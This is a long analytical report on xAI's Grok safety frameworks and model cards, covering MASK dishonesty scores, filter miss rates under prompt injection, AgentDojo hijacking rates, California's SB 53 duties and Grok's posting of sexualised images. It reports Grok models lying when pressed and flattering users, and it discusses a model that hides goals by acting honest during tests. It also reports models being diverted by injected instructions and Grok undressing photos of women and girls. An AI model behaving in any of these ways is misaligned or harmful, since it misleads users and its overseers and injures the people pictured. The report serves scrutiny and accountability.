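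The Grok 4 Fast card revealed a second discrepancy. xAI had written in its framework that its system prompt "directly instructs its models to not deceive or deliberately mislead the user", and its description of the test in the card repeated that Grok 4 Fast had such an instruction. In the results on the same page, xAI disclosed that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deceptive behaviour. The card's two statements contradict each other, and the admission is more likely to be accurate than the boilerplate, much of which xAI had carried over from the Grok 4 card.

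xAI then tried adding the missing instruction, a few sentences telling Grok to answer factual questions truthfully and to remind users of the truth if they asked for something false. The dishonesty rate fell from 0.47 to 0.21 with reasoning, and from 0.63 to 0.54 without it. Even the improved figure for the faster mode was over the limit. xAI nevertheless reported the model as deployed without the instruction, and recommended that developers who particularly cared about truthfulness add one themselves and keep reasoning switched on. This left customers to supply a safeguard that the framework had described as xAI's own.

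xAI deserves some credit for publishing both results, since it could have left them out and few people would have noticed. But in none of the five cards did it print either limit next to the score. Readers had to open the framework, find the number and make the comparison themselves.

### Grok 4.1 passes by one hundredth

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model lied on 49 percent of the questions in its thinking mode, in which it reasons before replying, and on 46 percent in its non-thinking mode. Both figures are below 50 percent, so Grok 4.1 met the criterion. How much confidence the 49 percent figure deserves depends on what it is meant to represent.

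If the 1,000 questions are a sample of all the situations in which someone might press Grok to lie, the standard error of Grok 4.1's score of 0.49 is the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000, or about 0.016. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.03, on each side of the score, so the underlying rate probably lies between about 0.46 and 0.52. This range includes the limit of 0.50. Without any other information, there is roughly a one in four chance that the true rate is above the limit.

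The same calculation gives Grok 4 an interval of about 0.40 to 0.46, entirely below the limit. The releases that failed remain above it, with intervals of 0.69 to 0.75 for Grok Code Fast 1 and 0.60 to 0.66 for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. A careful developer would want the whole interval below the limit, which on 1,000 questions requires a score of about 0.469 or less. Grok 4.1's non-thinking mode would pass that stricter test, but its thinking mode would not.

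xAI could answer that it promised a score "on MASK", not a rate across every imaginable situation, and that the score was 0.49. This is correct, and it is why Grok 4.1 counts as compliant. But the grading adds an uncertainty of its own. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4 percent of cases. About one verdict in seven was therefore different. If the errors run equally in both directions they largely cancel out, but an imbalance of barely a percentage point would be enough to put Grok 4.1 on the other side of the line.

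xAI wrote in the card that honesty training had made Grok 4.1 lie less often. In the same card it printed Grok 4's lower rate of 0.43 alongside the new ones. The two are consistent if xAI meant that Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training, but it gave no figure for that version. A customer moving from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 was getting a model that did worse on the company's chosen measure of honesty.

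### A modified test for Grok 4.20

Grok 4.20 scored 0.27, by far the best result of the five and apparently a great improvement on Grok 4. But xAI used "a modified version of the MASK dataset" and did not describe the modifications. It compared the new score with Grok 4's old score of 0.43 and concluded that the newer model was significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better. Grok 4's score was unchanged, which suggests that xAI didn't rerun it on the modified version. If it didn't, some of the difference could come from the changes to the test.

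It is also a little unclear whether 0.27 satisfies the criterion, because the December framework refers to MASK and the score comes from a variant of it. Only drastic modifications could have turned a failing score into 0.27, so Grok 4.20 probably complied in its single-agent mode. xAI did not run the test on the multi-agent mode because, it explained, MASK replaces the system prompt and so interferes with the instructions that each cooperating agent needs. This is a sensible technical reason, but xAI still released that mode without checking it against the only limit it had set for loss of control.

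The reporting on Grok 4 has a similar gap, which is harder to excuse. xAI published a dishonesty rate for the API version but not for the version in its consumer apps. System prompts affect this rate a great deal, so a result for one product is only indirect evidence about another.

### What a filter's misses show about restricted queries

The cards give much less information about the limit on restricted queries. Grok 4's card describes filters for biological and chemical weapons but gives no rate at which the filters, or the system as a whole, let restricted queries through. The cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast also omit this rate. xAI did report that all three models answered almost none of a set of harmful requests, but those requests showed clear criminal intent and ranged from fraud to terrorism. The result therefore doesn't show how often restricted queries get through, since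 these are technical questions about biology and chemistry, many of which a student might innocently ask.

The one piece of outside evidence about Grok 4 comes from AI Lab Watch, which reported that in the week after the card appeared, the model still answered a plain request for how to make a nerve agent, and that it soon stopped doing so. A single answer is weak evidence that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's limit, which permits up to 49 in 1,000. But the request was about as direct as a chemical weapons request can be, and the filters xAI had just described should have caught it.

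Grok 4.1's card is the only one with figures. xAI had a new filter, which it called more robust than the old one, and measured its false negative rate, the share of restricted prompts it failed to block. Rounded to the nearest percent, the filter missed 3 percent of the biology prompts and 0 percent of the chemistry prompts. When the testers added prompt injection, text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 percent of the biology prompts and 12 percent of the chemistry prompts.

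A filter miss rate of 0.20 does not by itself show a breach of the 0.05 limit, because the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filter. The system's answer rate is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of missed prompts that the model answers.

The filter missed 3% of direct biology questions. Even if Grok 4.1 had answered all of those, its answer rate would have been 0.03, under the limit of 0.05. So on the natural reading of the criterion, and assuming that the card's prompts resemble those the limit is based on, Grok 4.1 complied for direct questions.

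With prompt injection, whether Grok stays under the 5 percent threshold depends on how often it answers the prompts that get through. In biology, 20 percent get through, so Grok must answer fewer than a quarter of those. In chemistry, it could answer up to about 42 percent of the prompts that get through.

xAI did not report how often this happens, and its other results point both ways. In the same card, the thinking mode answered 7 percent of openly harmful requests. If that rate applied here, the system would answer about 1.4 percent of the injected biology prompts, well within the limit. But xAI trains its models to refuse only when the intent to cause harm is clear, and a technical question about growing a pathogen may show no intent at all. If Grok answered nine in ten of them, the rate would be 18 percent, more than three times the limit. Since xAI never specified whether the criterion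 covers such tricks, even that would leave room for argument about compliance. It would leave much less about safety.

xAI again left the numbers out of the Grok 4.20 card. It wrote that its input filter "refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". The Grok 4.1 card had the same sentence, word for word, but supported it with a table of miss rates. Without such a table, "almost all" could mean 99 percent or 90.

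xAI had said only that it might publish such results, so withholding them broke no firm promise in the framework. But the Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. For four of the five releases, nobody outside xAI could do this for the limit that deals with weapons.

### Scores without a limit

xAI set no maximum for the other results in the cards, so they can't show a breach, but several of them got worse between versions of Grok.

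xAI mainly measured sycophancy as the rate at which a model adopts a user's mistaken suggestion. That rate rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 in Grok 4.1 with thinking and 0.23 without, even though xAI wrote that its training had reduced sycophancy. It then fell to 0.04 in Grok 4.20. On a different test, in which the user expresses an opinion rather than a wrong answer, xAI found hardly any change from Grok 4 (0.36 against 0.35), so the improvement may not extend far beyond factual questions. Political bias, on xAI's scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 in Grok 4 to 0.79 or higher in Grok 4 Fast.

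Two tests concern agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm measures how often a model goes along with an openly malicious task such as fraud or cybercrime. AgentDojo measures how often injected instructions divert a model from a harmless task, for example by making it send private data to a stranger. On AgentHarm, Grok 4 scored 0.14 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.30. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 0.02 for Grok 4 to 0.05 for Grok 4.1's thinking mode and 0.33 for Grok 4.20.

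An attack success rate of one in three is bad for a product that may read its users' email. It is worse because xAI had named hijacking as one of two faults of earlier Groks and presented Grok 4 as largely having fixed it. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI did not comment on the rise or mention any difference in test settings, which might explain part of it. It reused its sentence from November saying that its safety training "is able to greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system". xAI had also described Grok Code Fast 1 as robust to prompt injection, above a table showing that 26.9 percent of the attacks succeeded.

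#### Refusal tests that ran only in English

xAI described its refusal test for Grok 4 as thousands of harmful requests translated into English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and reported an answer rate of 0.00. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that a settings mistake had caused only the English requests to run for its previous model cards. With all six languages, Grok 4.1's answer rate was 0.07 in one mode and 0.05 in the other.

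xAI warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable, so the rise doesn't prove that Grok 4.1 was worse. It may be that the earlier models were equally willing to help in Arabic or Russian and nobody had checked. The company disclosed this without any outside pressure that is visible, which is how a model card ought to work. The error had nevertheless survived three cards in a row, and an external reviewer with access to the results might have spotted it sooner. Grok 4.20 returned to 0.00 on what xAI described as the multilingual set.

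Most of xAI's jailbreak results are also close to zero, but Microsoft, which sells Grok models through its cloud service and runs its own safety evaluations, reached a different conclusion. In its catalogue page *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, Microsoft rated this fast variant of Grok 4.1 less safe and more vulnerable to jailbreaks than other models it had evaluated and sold directly. It reached the same conclusion about a later model in *grok-4.3*, and it requires customers to add Microsoft's safety messages and content filter to both. Microsoft may have tested the models without all of xAI's filters, and it tested different versions from those in the table. But the contrast suggests that xAI's fixed set of single-message jailbreaks is easier to resist than what a determined user would try.

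#### Virology scores and the weight on the filters

Tested without their safeguards, all the releases in the table with a virology result scored above the human experts, who averaged 22.1 percent. Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the API and 71 percent in the consumer version, while Grok Code Fast 1 scored lowest, at 28.7 percent. xAI fairly cautioned that the human averages probably understate what a specialist can do within their own narrow field, but a score of 60 percent is still not reassuring.

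In the later Grok 4.20 card, xAI reported Grok 4's virology score as 0.55 instead of 0.60, without explaining the difference. The change is small, and a rerun could easily account for it, but xAI should have noted it.

xAI's limits do not cap these scores, so the safeguards carry nearly all the weight. If a model knows more practical virology than most virologists, the share of restricted questions it answers becomes the most important safety number in the card, and it is the one that xAI left out most often.

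#### How much depends on the system prompt

In Grok 4's card, xAI called explicit instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against deception and bias. In the experiment with Grok 4 Fast, a few sentences of such instructions cut the rate of lying by more than half when the model reasoned first, but made much less difference when it didn't. Ren and colleagues had found modest gains from a similar instruction, of 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, on two much older models.

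Grok 4 scored only 0.07 below the limit, and xAI didn't publish its score without the instruction. Another unauthorised edit like those of early 2025 might therefore have pushed the model over the limit.

By Grok 4.1, xAI was relying more on training the model to be honest, which is harder to undo by accident. But Grok 4.20 was easier to misuse through its system prompt. In an automated audit, xAI gave the model system prompts that encouraged misuse, and it cooperated in 32 percent of the scenarios, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1 and 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the model following system prompts more closely. It had also offered better instruction-following as a possible reason for the improved honesty score, so the change that may have made Grok more truthful under xAI's instructions may also have made it more dangerous when other people write the prompt.

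### Whether the limits were worth meeting

Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch that xAI's limit on lying would not have kept anyone safe even if xAI stayed within it. A week after first publishing his critique, he wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement.

His main objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with loss of control, the danger it is supposed to address. People who worry about that danger mostly fear a model that hides goals of its own. Such a model would have reason to behave honestly during tests so that its developer would trust and release it, so it could score very well on MASK. A model that scores badly is usually just too compliant with whoever wrote its instructions.

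He also considered 50 percent far too high even if the test were a good one. The results that Ren and colleagues published in March 2025 support his view. Of the ten leading models in their main table, eight were already under 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 26.6 percent, and Grok 2 had the highest, at 63 percent. The limit required xAI to improve on its past record, but most of its competitors could have met it with the models they already had.

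A very bad MASK score is still a warning, even though the test can't prove that a model is safe, and anyone can run it. Across the 27 models tested in the MASK paper, those trained with more computing power were more factually accurate but did not lie less, and if anything lied more. A developer therefore can't expect to meet a limit on lying simply by building a bigger model, as it can with many benchmarks that companies present as evidence of safety. It has to work on honesty deliberately. People who supervise AI systems also depend on those systems' reports, and a model that will contradict its own beliefs because a prompt rewards it is a poor source of information about its own work.

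This is a modest defence. It justifies including MASK among several tests, not relying on it alone or setting the bar at one half.

Another objection is that MASK often measures acting. A model told to play a zoo's marketing assistant may treat the exchange as a performance. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out obvious fiction. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, and its answers matched their verdicts 83.6 percent of the time. That shows the model could tell its statements were false, but it doesn't quite rule out acting, since an actor would also admit afterwards that his lines were untrue.

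xAI eventually adopted this complaint itself. For xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published after the limits had gone, it used a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing. The dishonesty rate came out at 0.67 percent, and xAI described it as an indicator rather than something to pass or fail. It gave no results for older models on the new version, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall from 27 percent came from a more honest model and how much from gentler marking. The correction also goes too far if it excuses the kind of role that businesses really give chatbots. A tourist who writes to a zoo and gets a false answer has been misled, whatever the model took itself to be doing.

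The limit on restricted queries is much closer to a real danger, because it measures whether Grok gives out the help that a person building a weapon would need. But it treats each question as a single attempt, while a real attacker can keep trying. If a system answered 1 in 20 rewordings of a dangerous question, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one answer in 14 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 percent. In practice attempts are not independent. Some questions would never get through, but someone who finds a trick that works can reuse it. Stein-Perlman therefore wanted xAI to have skilled people attack the whole system and to watch for new jailbreaks after release, in addition to measuring a rate on a fixed list.

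xAI seemed to accept that two numbers were not enough. In August 2025 it wrote under both limits that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. In December xAI repeated the plan in the same words, and had not added any.

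## Safety documents for the 2026 releases

xAI dated its second framework December 30, 2025, and two days later its safety documents stopped being purely voluntary. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), which California passed in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that publishes its safety tests late, or ignores its own framework, may now be breaking a law as well as a promise.

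### What California requires

As passed, the Act covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI does not disclose how much computation its recent models took, but it wrote in the December text of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF) that the document complied with the Act. Only large developers have to publish a framework, so xAI evidently considered itself one.

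A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second main duty is to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report contains basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report, so xAI's cards now have a deadline, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the company's own frameworks had set.

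The Act defines catastrophe so narrowly that posts praising Hitler fall well outside it. Under the definition xAI reproduced, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

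Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would be negligible for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith.

### From launch to model card

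xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. The time it has taken to publish them has varied greatly.

| Model | Public release | First model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | August 26, 2025 | Little or none |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | None |
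| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | March 10, 2026, for developers | April 7, 2026 | 28 days |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 to 9, 2026 | July 14, 2026 (revised July 20) | 5 to 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 (revised August 17) | None |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The card dates are the ones xAI printed on the documents, which it may have posted a little later. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) gives the release date for Grok 4 Fast. The release date for Grok 4.20 comes from a weaker source, AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, though the model names listed there contain "0309", which fits a release around March 9.

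After a bad start with Grok 4, xAI published its model cards more or less on time for the rest of 2025, though no law yet required it to. The two delays in 2026 came after the law took effect.

Grok 4.20 had the longer delay, but Grok 4.5 is the clearer case. Musk announced on June 28 that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Tesla is a separate company, but the Act does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so the delay probably runs from the public launch rather than from this test. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported the launch on July 8, while Musk gave July 9 as the date for general access, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026).

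Forkast reported that the company had released the model without a model card or any safety test results. It contrasted this with OpenAI's detailed card for GPT-5.6, which described cases where that model claimed to have done work it had not done or took destructive actions.

xAI has two possible defences. The Act accepts the required information in any prominent place on a company's website, so a missing card is not automatically a missing report. This doesn't fit well with Forkast's account, because a large developer's report has to include results on catastrophic risk. The other defence is that a model is only a minor update. That might work for some releases, but Grok 4.5 was the first public model built on a new 1.5-trillion-parameter base, about three times the size of the model then running Grok on X.

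On these facts, xAI probably broke the timing rule with Grok 4.5, though for less than a week. Grok 4.20's four-week delay would be the more serious breach if xAI published nothing equivalent in March. Neither conclusion is a legal finding, which would require the Attorney General to bring a case.

xAI also makes it hard to excuse the delays as time spent testing. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post from September, the company wrote that it tests biological capability and other risks before it releases a model. If it did this for Grok 4.5, it had at least some of the results on launch day and could have published them. If it did not, it had a worse problem than a late card, because by then its own framework made such tests a condition of release.

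### The framework of June 30

That condition is new. The FAIF that took effect on June 30, 2026, eight days before Grok 4.5's launch, differs from the December version in almost every part an outsider could check.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on lying | Below 1 in 2 on MASK | None published |
| Limit on restricted biology and chemistry queries | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | None published |
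| Safety tests | Names several, including MASK and the virology test | Names none |
| Condition for release | Meets the two limits, but benefits "may outweigh" a bad result | Tests are "a precondition for release", and the risks must be acceptable |
| Employees who report breaches | Anonymous reporting, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" is one source of warnings |
| Imminent threats | May notify law enforcement | Sends incident reports to authorities where the law requires it |
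| Thieves it guards against | Motivated non-state actors | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups |
| TFAIA | Claims to comply | Does not mention it |

xAI took much of the new text's structure and vocabulary from the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice, which it had signed in 2025. The framework now covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN for short), cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For each one, xAI says it will gather outside information, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

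Some of the changes are improvements. In the June text, xAI says it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable, which is close to the promise in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. The June text also drops the clause that let expected benefits outweigh a bad test result, as well as the exception for dangerous information that anyone could find with an internet search. Its security goal is more ambitious. Read on its own, it contains the firmest rule on releases that xAI has published.

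It is difficult to check whether xAI has followed the June text. To decide what is acceptable, the company reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. It does not publish the tiers, how many there are, the tests that place a model in one, or the size of the margins. The final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Under the old limit, outsiders could calculate for themselves that Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast had exceeded it. That limit relied on MASK, a poor test of loss of control, and good judgment is better than mechanical obedience to a weak benchmark. However, only xAI can determine whether a release fails under the June text.

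This also differs from common practice. METR found in August 2024 that every safety policy it studied used capability thresholds. xAI still refers to thresholds, but a reader cannot tell what they are.

The June framework does not explain why xAI removed the only two numerical limits. It contains only a general remark that the company may alter its approach as it gains experience. Removing the limits is a material modification on any ordinary reading, so the Act required xAI to publish a justification by July 30. If xAI did not publish one separately, it broke that rule. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to give reasons for changes in public. The Act also requires xAI to describe how it defines its thresholds, and it is doubtful whether a bare mention of "tiers" does so. Companies may withhold sensitive details under the Act, but they must then describe what kind of material they removed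 and why, as far as they safely can. The June framework contains no such description.

xAI dropped both of its whistleblower clauses. In December it had said that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, with protection from retaliation, and that they could take concerns about imminent threats to the government. The June text mentions anonymous reporting only as something that monitoring after release "may include". Staff do not lose all protection, since California law bars retaliation against certain employees of frontier developers and requires large ones to run an anonymous channel. However, the law protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas xAI's promise had covered its employees in general. An engineer in another team who noticed that xAI had skipped a test had clearer protection on paper in May than in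 July.

xAI's commitments are also weak on timing. xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. Later in the same document, it makes evaluation a precondition for release. The two passages are consistent if a smaller evaluation is enough for most releases. According to IANS, Musk planned to release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. If xAI ran only one full assessment a year, most of those models would get only a smaller evaluation.

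The June version was still the one in use in mid-August, when the company cited it in the card for Grok 4.6.

### "Sub-threshold" biology

The stated purpose of the cards also changed. xAI introduced its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) as an assessment of the model's "safety profile", divided into malicious use and loss of control. Three months later, in the card for Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the "primary purpose of this model card is to detail the capabilities" of the model and show where it is most useful. The first 13 of that card's 22 pages deal almost entirely with coding, office work, research and search. Safety results fill most of the rest, but xAI now presents them as part of a product description.

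The central safety claim is that Grok 4.5 has "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The model scored 65.5 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, almost three times the expert virologists' average, and correctly answered 90.9 percent of the biology questions in the WMDP test. xAI did not state the threshold for these scores, and neither version of the card lists the FAIF among its references.

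xAI's earlier documents make the claim harder to accept. In its draft of February 2025, the example thresholds were 15 percent for the virology test and 65 percent for WMDP biology. In August 2025 xAI called biology Grok 4's area of highest concern, when the model scored 60 percent on the virology test through the API and 71 percent in the consumer version. A year later, a score between those two was "sub-threshold". The company may have concluded that test scores overstate what a would-be attacker could do in a laboratory, which is a respectable view, and a threshold based on practical help could sit well above any score on a quiz. But it did not make that argument.

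It wrote instead that the results indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". But trained people need a chatbot's help least. The more common worry is that a model will give people without years of laboratory experience help they would otherwise need from an expert, and a model that outscores experts at fixing failed experiments might do that.

The card reports refusal rates for Grok 4.5 with all its safeguards on, which most earlier cards did not do for their models. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry queries. Its failure rates, about 2.1 and 3.3 percent, would have met xAI's old limit of 5 percent if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. xAI had withdrawn that limit before it published these results.

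The result applies only where those safeguards are running. For Grok 4, xAI had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on every product. It wrote that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with such filters. It later wrote that Grok 4.6 has them "on some deployment surfaces", but did not list which ones. Customers can reach both models through the API, the coding tool Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside gateways. It is unknown how much of the 97.9 percent remains without the filters.

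#### Tests that disappeared

In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI replaced MASK with the more lenient MASK-Rectified, and it dropped some other tests altogether.

The Grok 4.5 card omits AgentDojo, in which about a third of the attacks with hidden instructions had succeeded against Grok 4.20. It has no other test of that kind, although xAI calls the model "highly agentic" and made it the default in its coding tool. The card's jailbreak test places attacks in the user's message or the system prompt, not in the files and web pages that an agent reads while it works. AgentHarm, on which Grok 4.20 had also done worse than its predecessors, is missing too.

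xAI likewise cut back its coverage of whole risk areas just as the framework added one. The Grok 4.20 card has a section on harmful manipulation and another on loss of control. The June framework names both among its four main areas, but the Grok 4.5 card has a section on neither. The nearest thing is a page on "behaviors", with scores for bias, honesty and sycophancy. Evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so this is thin material for a report that is supposed to summarise a large developer's assessment of it.

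#### What changed in six days

xAI revised the Grok 4.5 card on July 20 and marked the new date on the cover, but included no list of changes. Comparing the two versions turns up several.

The difference most relevant to safety concerns the biology tests. In the first version, xAI wrote that it had scored WMDP "under release-tracked safeguards", meaning with the safeguards on. In the second, xAI wrote that it had run the biology and chemistry tests without any safeguards unless otherwise stated. The scores are identical to the decimal. One of the descriptions is probably wrong, although the safeguards might have made no difference to a multiple-choice test. The score of 90.9 percent measures what the model knows if the safeguards were off, but would mean that they blocked almost nothing in the test if they were on.

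The first version listed scores of 80.4 percent for Grok 4.5 and zero for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a test of building working exploits for known software flaws. Opus scored zero because it had refused every task. The revision replaced the zero with 78.1 percent, Anthropic's own figure for Opus without safeguards, and added two models that scored higher than Grok. This was a fair correction, since the test is supposed to measure ability rather than willingness to do the tasks.

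The revision also made the card worse, almost certainly because xAI pasted in the wrong scores for DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through repeated web searches. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8 percent. In the revision, the scores are 38.4 and 40.7 percent, exactly the two models' scores in the same card for RelBench, an unrelated test on databases. In the card for Grok 4.6, both DeepSearchQA scores are back to their original values.

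One careful proofreading would have caught the error about web searches. The error endangers nobody, but readers have to trust the same document for the biology results. Both versions also omit the model's release date, which the Act requires in a transparency report.

### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

xAI did better on procedure with Grok 4.6. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the launch on August 12, the date on the card. When the company revised the card five days later, it added a changelog, which says that it had corrected results on hacking, self-harm, honesty and legal work. It does not give the old figures, so a reader without the first version cannot tell whether the corrections were large.

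The claim about thresholds became more specific and less accurate. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge" and cites the June framework as the document that "defines the capability thresholds". That framework defines no capability threshold that a reader could apply, though xAI may well have thresholds in an internal document, and Grok 4.6 may be below them. xAI would be wise to correct the statement, since the Act forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework.

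Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, slightly more than Grok 4.5. Its refusals mostly improved. It caught all the dangerous biology and chemistry queries in xAI's internal sets, and it complied with 0.04 percent of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73 percent. On StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. The dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified rose from 0.67 to 1.90 percent, and failures on the self-harm test rose from 0.50 to 0.84 percent. These rates are low, and small changes may be noise. But xAI's own refusal sets are easier than some other tests, since the company LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 refused only 59.2 percent of dangerous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research. According to xAI, that was still the best result of any model LatchBio tested.

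SpaceXAI also wrote that it had given outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and that they had confirmed the company's findings on hacking ability. It did not name the evaluators or describe their tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed in May to let the US government test its models, so government testers could be among them. The Act calls for large developers to disclose the extent of outside involvement, and SpaceXAI's one sentence does so only minimally.

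According to the card, an earlier version of Grok 4.6 was assigned to speed up its own chat service. In five hours it worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes, three of which xAI put into use. The gains were small, between 1.5 and 3.1 percent. xAI presented this as evidence of usefulness, under the heading "R&D enablement", and wrote that such abilities reinforce "the model-training loop". Another developer would probably have reported it under risks. METR lists automated AI research among the dangers for which companies have set thresholds, because a system that improves its successors could advance faster than its developers can test it. xAI's June framework does not list automated AI research as a risk area. The December version had at least said that xAI might publish the share of its code that its models write.

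Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) reported that it uses a new base model. xAI could therefore hardly call it a minor update, and the duty to publish a transparency report at launch applies to it as clearly as to any Grok. The company said that the model had new safeguards and had set records for blocking malicious requests on LatchBio's biology test and on HackerBench. Outsiders cannot check the HackerBench record because the test is internal to xAI. Deutscher's article does not mention a model card, but launch coverage often leaves such documents out, so the omission is little evidence of whether xAI published one.

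### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, eight days after that launch, SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord carries no penalties, and its text contained no dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

The administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It started a 120-day clock for its work and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that failed to do so, since the news site Semafor described the accord as nonbinding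 (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

The six companies received the dates when they met the task force on December 3. By December 31, each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards, Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

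This is SpaceX's first dated safety promise since the framework update that xAI had planned for May 2025 and delivered late. If the company names the auditor, outsiders can easily verify the hiring. The audit could still easily be poor, because a company can choose an auditor that asks little or show it only public information. To judge whether xAI follows its framework, the auditor would need the unpublished risk tiers, the results for each model and the date of every test.

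xAI had been moving in the other direction. Its December 2025 framework had a section on "public transparency and third-party review", in which it said it might give qualified outside testers unredacted information. The June version has no such section, and it leaves checks on whether staff follow the framework to the company's own governance and compliance reviews.

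## The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

xAI's second framework is dated December 30, 2025. By then, people on X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Over the next nine days, it posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, according to the lower of the two main estimates. Some of its images showed children.

To make these images, a user replied to someone's photo, tagged @grok and typed an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". xAI's image generator altered the photo, and the Grok account posted the new version in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such a picture used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with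 one short post.

Strangers made most of these requests. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok for any purpose. Of these, 95 percent were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. In several cases, teenage girls had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to be shown as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok for sexualised versions. Grok complied in every example Bouchaud listed.

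### Seven months of warning

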